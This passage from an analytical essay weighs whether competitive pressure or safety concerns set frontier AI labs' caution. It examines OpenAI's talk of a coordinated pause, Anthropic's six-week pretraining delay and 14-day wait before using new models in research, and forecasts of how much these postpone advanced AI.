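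Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary safety pause with other labs. This suggests that competition affects OpenAI's threshold, since a company concerned only with its own models' safety wouldn't need its rivals to agree. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. If OpenAI could use idle training hardware to serve customers, the September pause may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems.

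Employees of the labs describe the same pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 of them, says that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. These employees chose to sign, so they may not be typical, but they are well placed to know whether competition affects their employers' decisions.

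### Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic's delay is harder to reconcile with the competition prediction, because nothing had gone wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

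Delaying one model by six weeks appears to postpone danger by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Its median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

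The delay could still have mattered even if the estimate is right. Better security for the model's weights is worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later, and Anthropic can lose customers by releasing a product late without slowing the field. But the estimate implies that Anthropic could delay and remain competitive, and a skeptic can fairly reply that companies will make sacrifices of this size and no larger.

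*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. This could mean that markets reward caution, as the safety prediction requires, but it could equally mean that investors considered the delay too small to matter. The shares had been moving a lot since their debut less than two weeks earlier, so one morning's rise is weak evidence for either explanation.

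Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. This restricts the new model's autonomy in one kind of work, because it can't yet help build its successor. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait in place throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found a delay of 37 days to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

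Amodei wants the law to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of less than 15 days on its own. In the model, a wait that binds every lab removes the $2 that a careful firm loses to its rivals, so a lab can accept a much longer one. The gap between the two waits is probably the best evidence that competition limits caution even at a company that wants to be careful. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer badly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

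Binding rules wouldn't remove the competitive pressure, because labs would still have a reason to argue that they had met the standard. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects labs to do this with safety cases. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on judgment, which the pressure to continue would influence. A fixed waiting period is harder to manipulate, since anyone with access to the records can check whether it has passed.

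Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment, and a company might reasonably start with a short wait to learn what it disrupts. Its next step will help show whether safety or competition determines the length. Moving to 60 days while its rivals have no wait would be strong evidence for the safety prediction, but moving only once a law binds those rivals would show that competition had determined the length.
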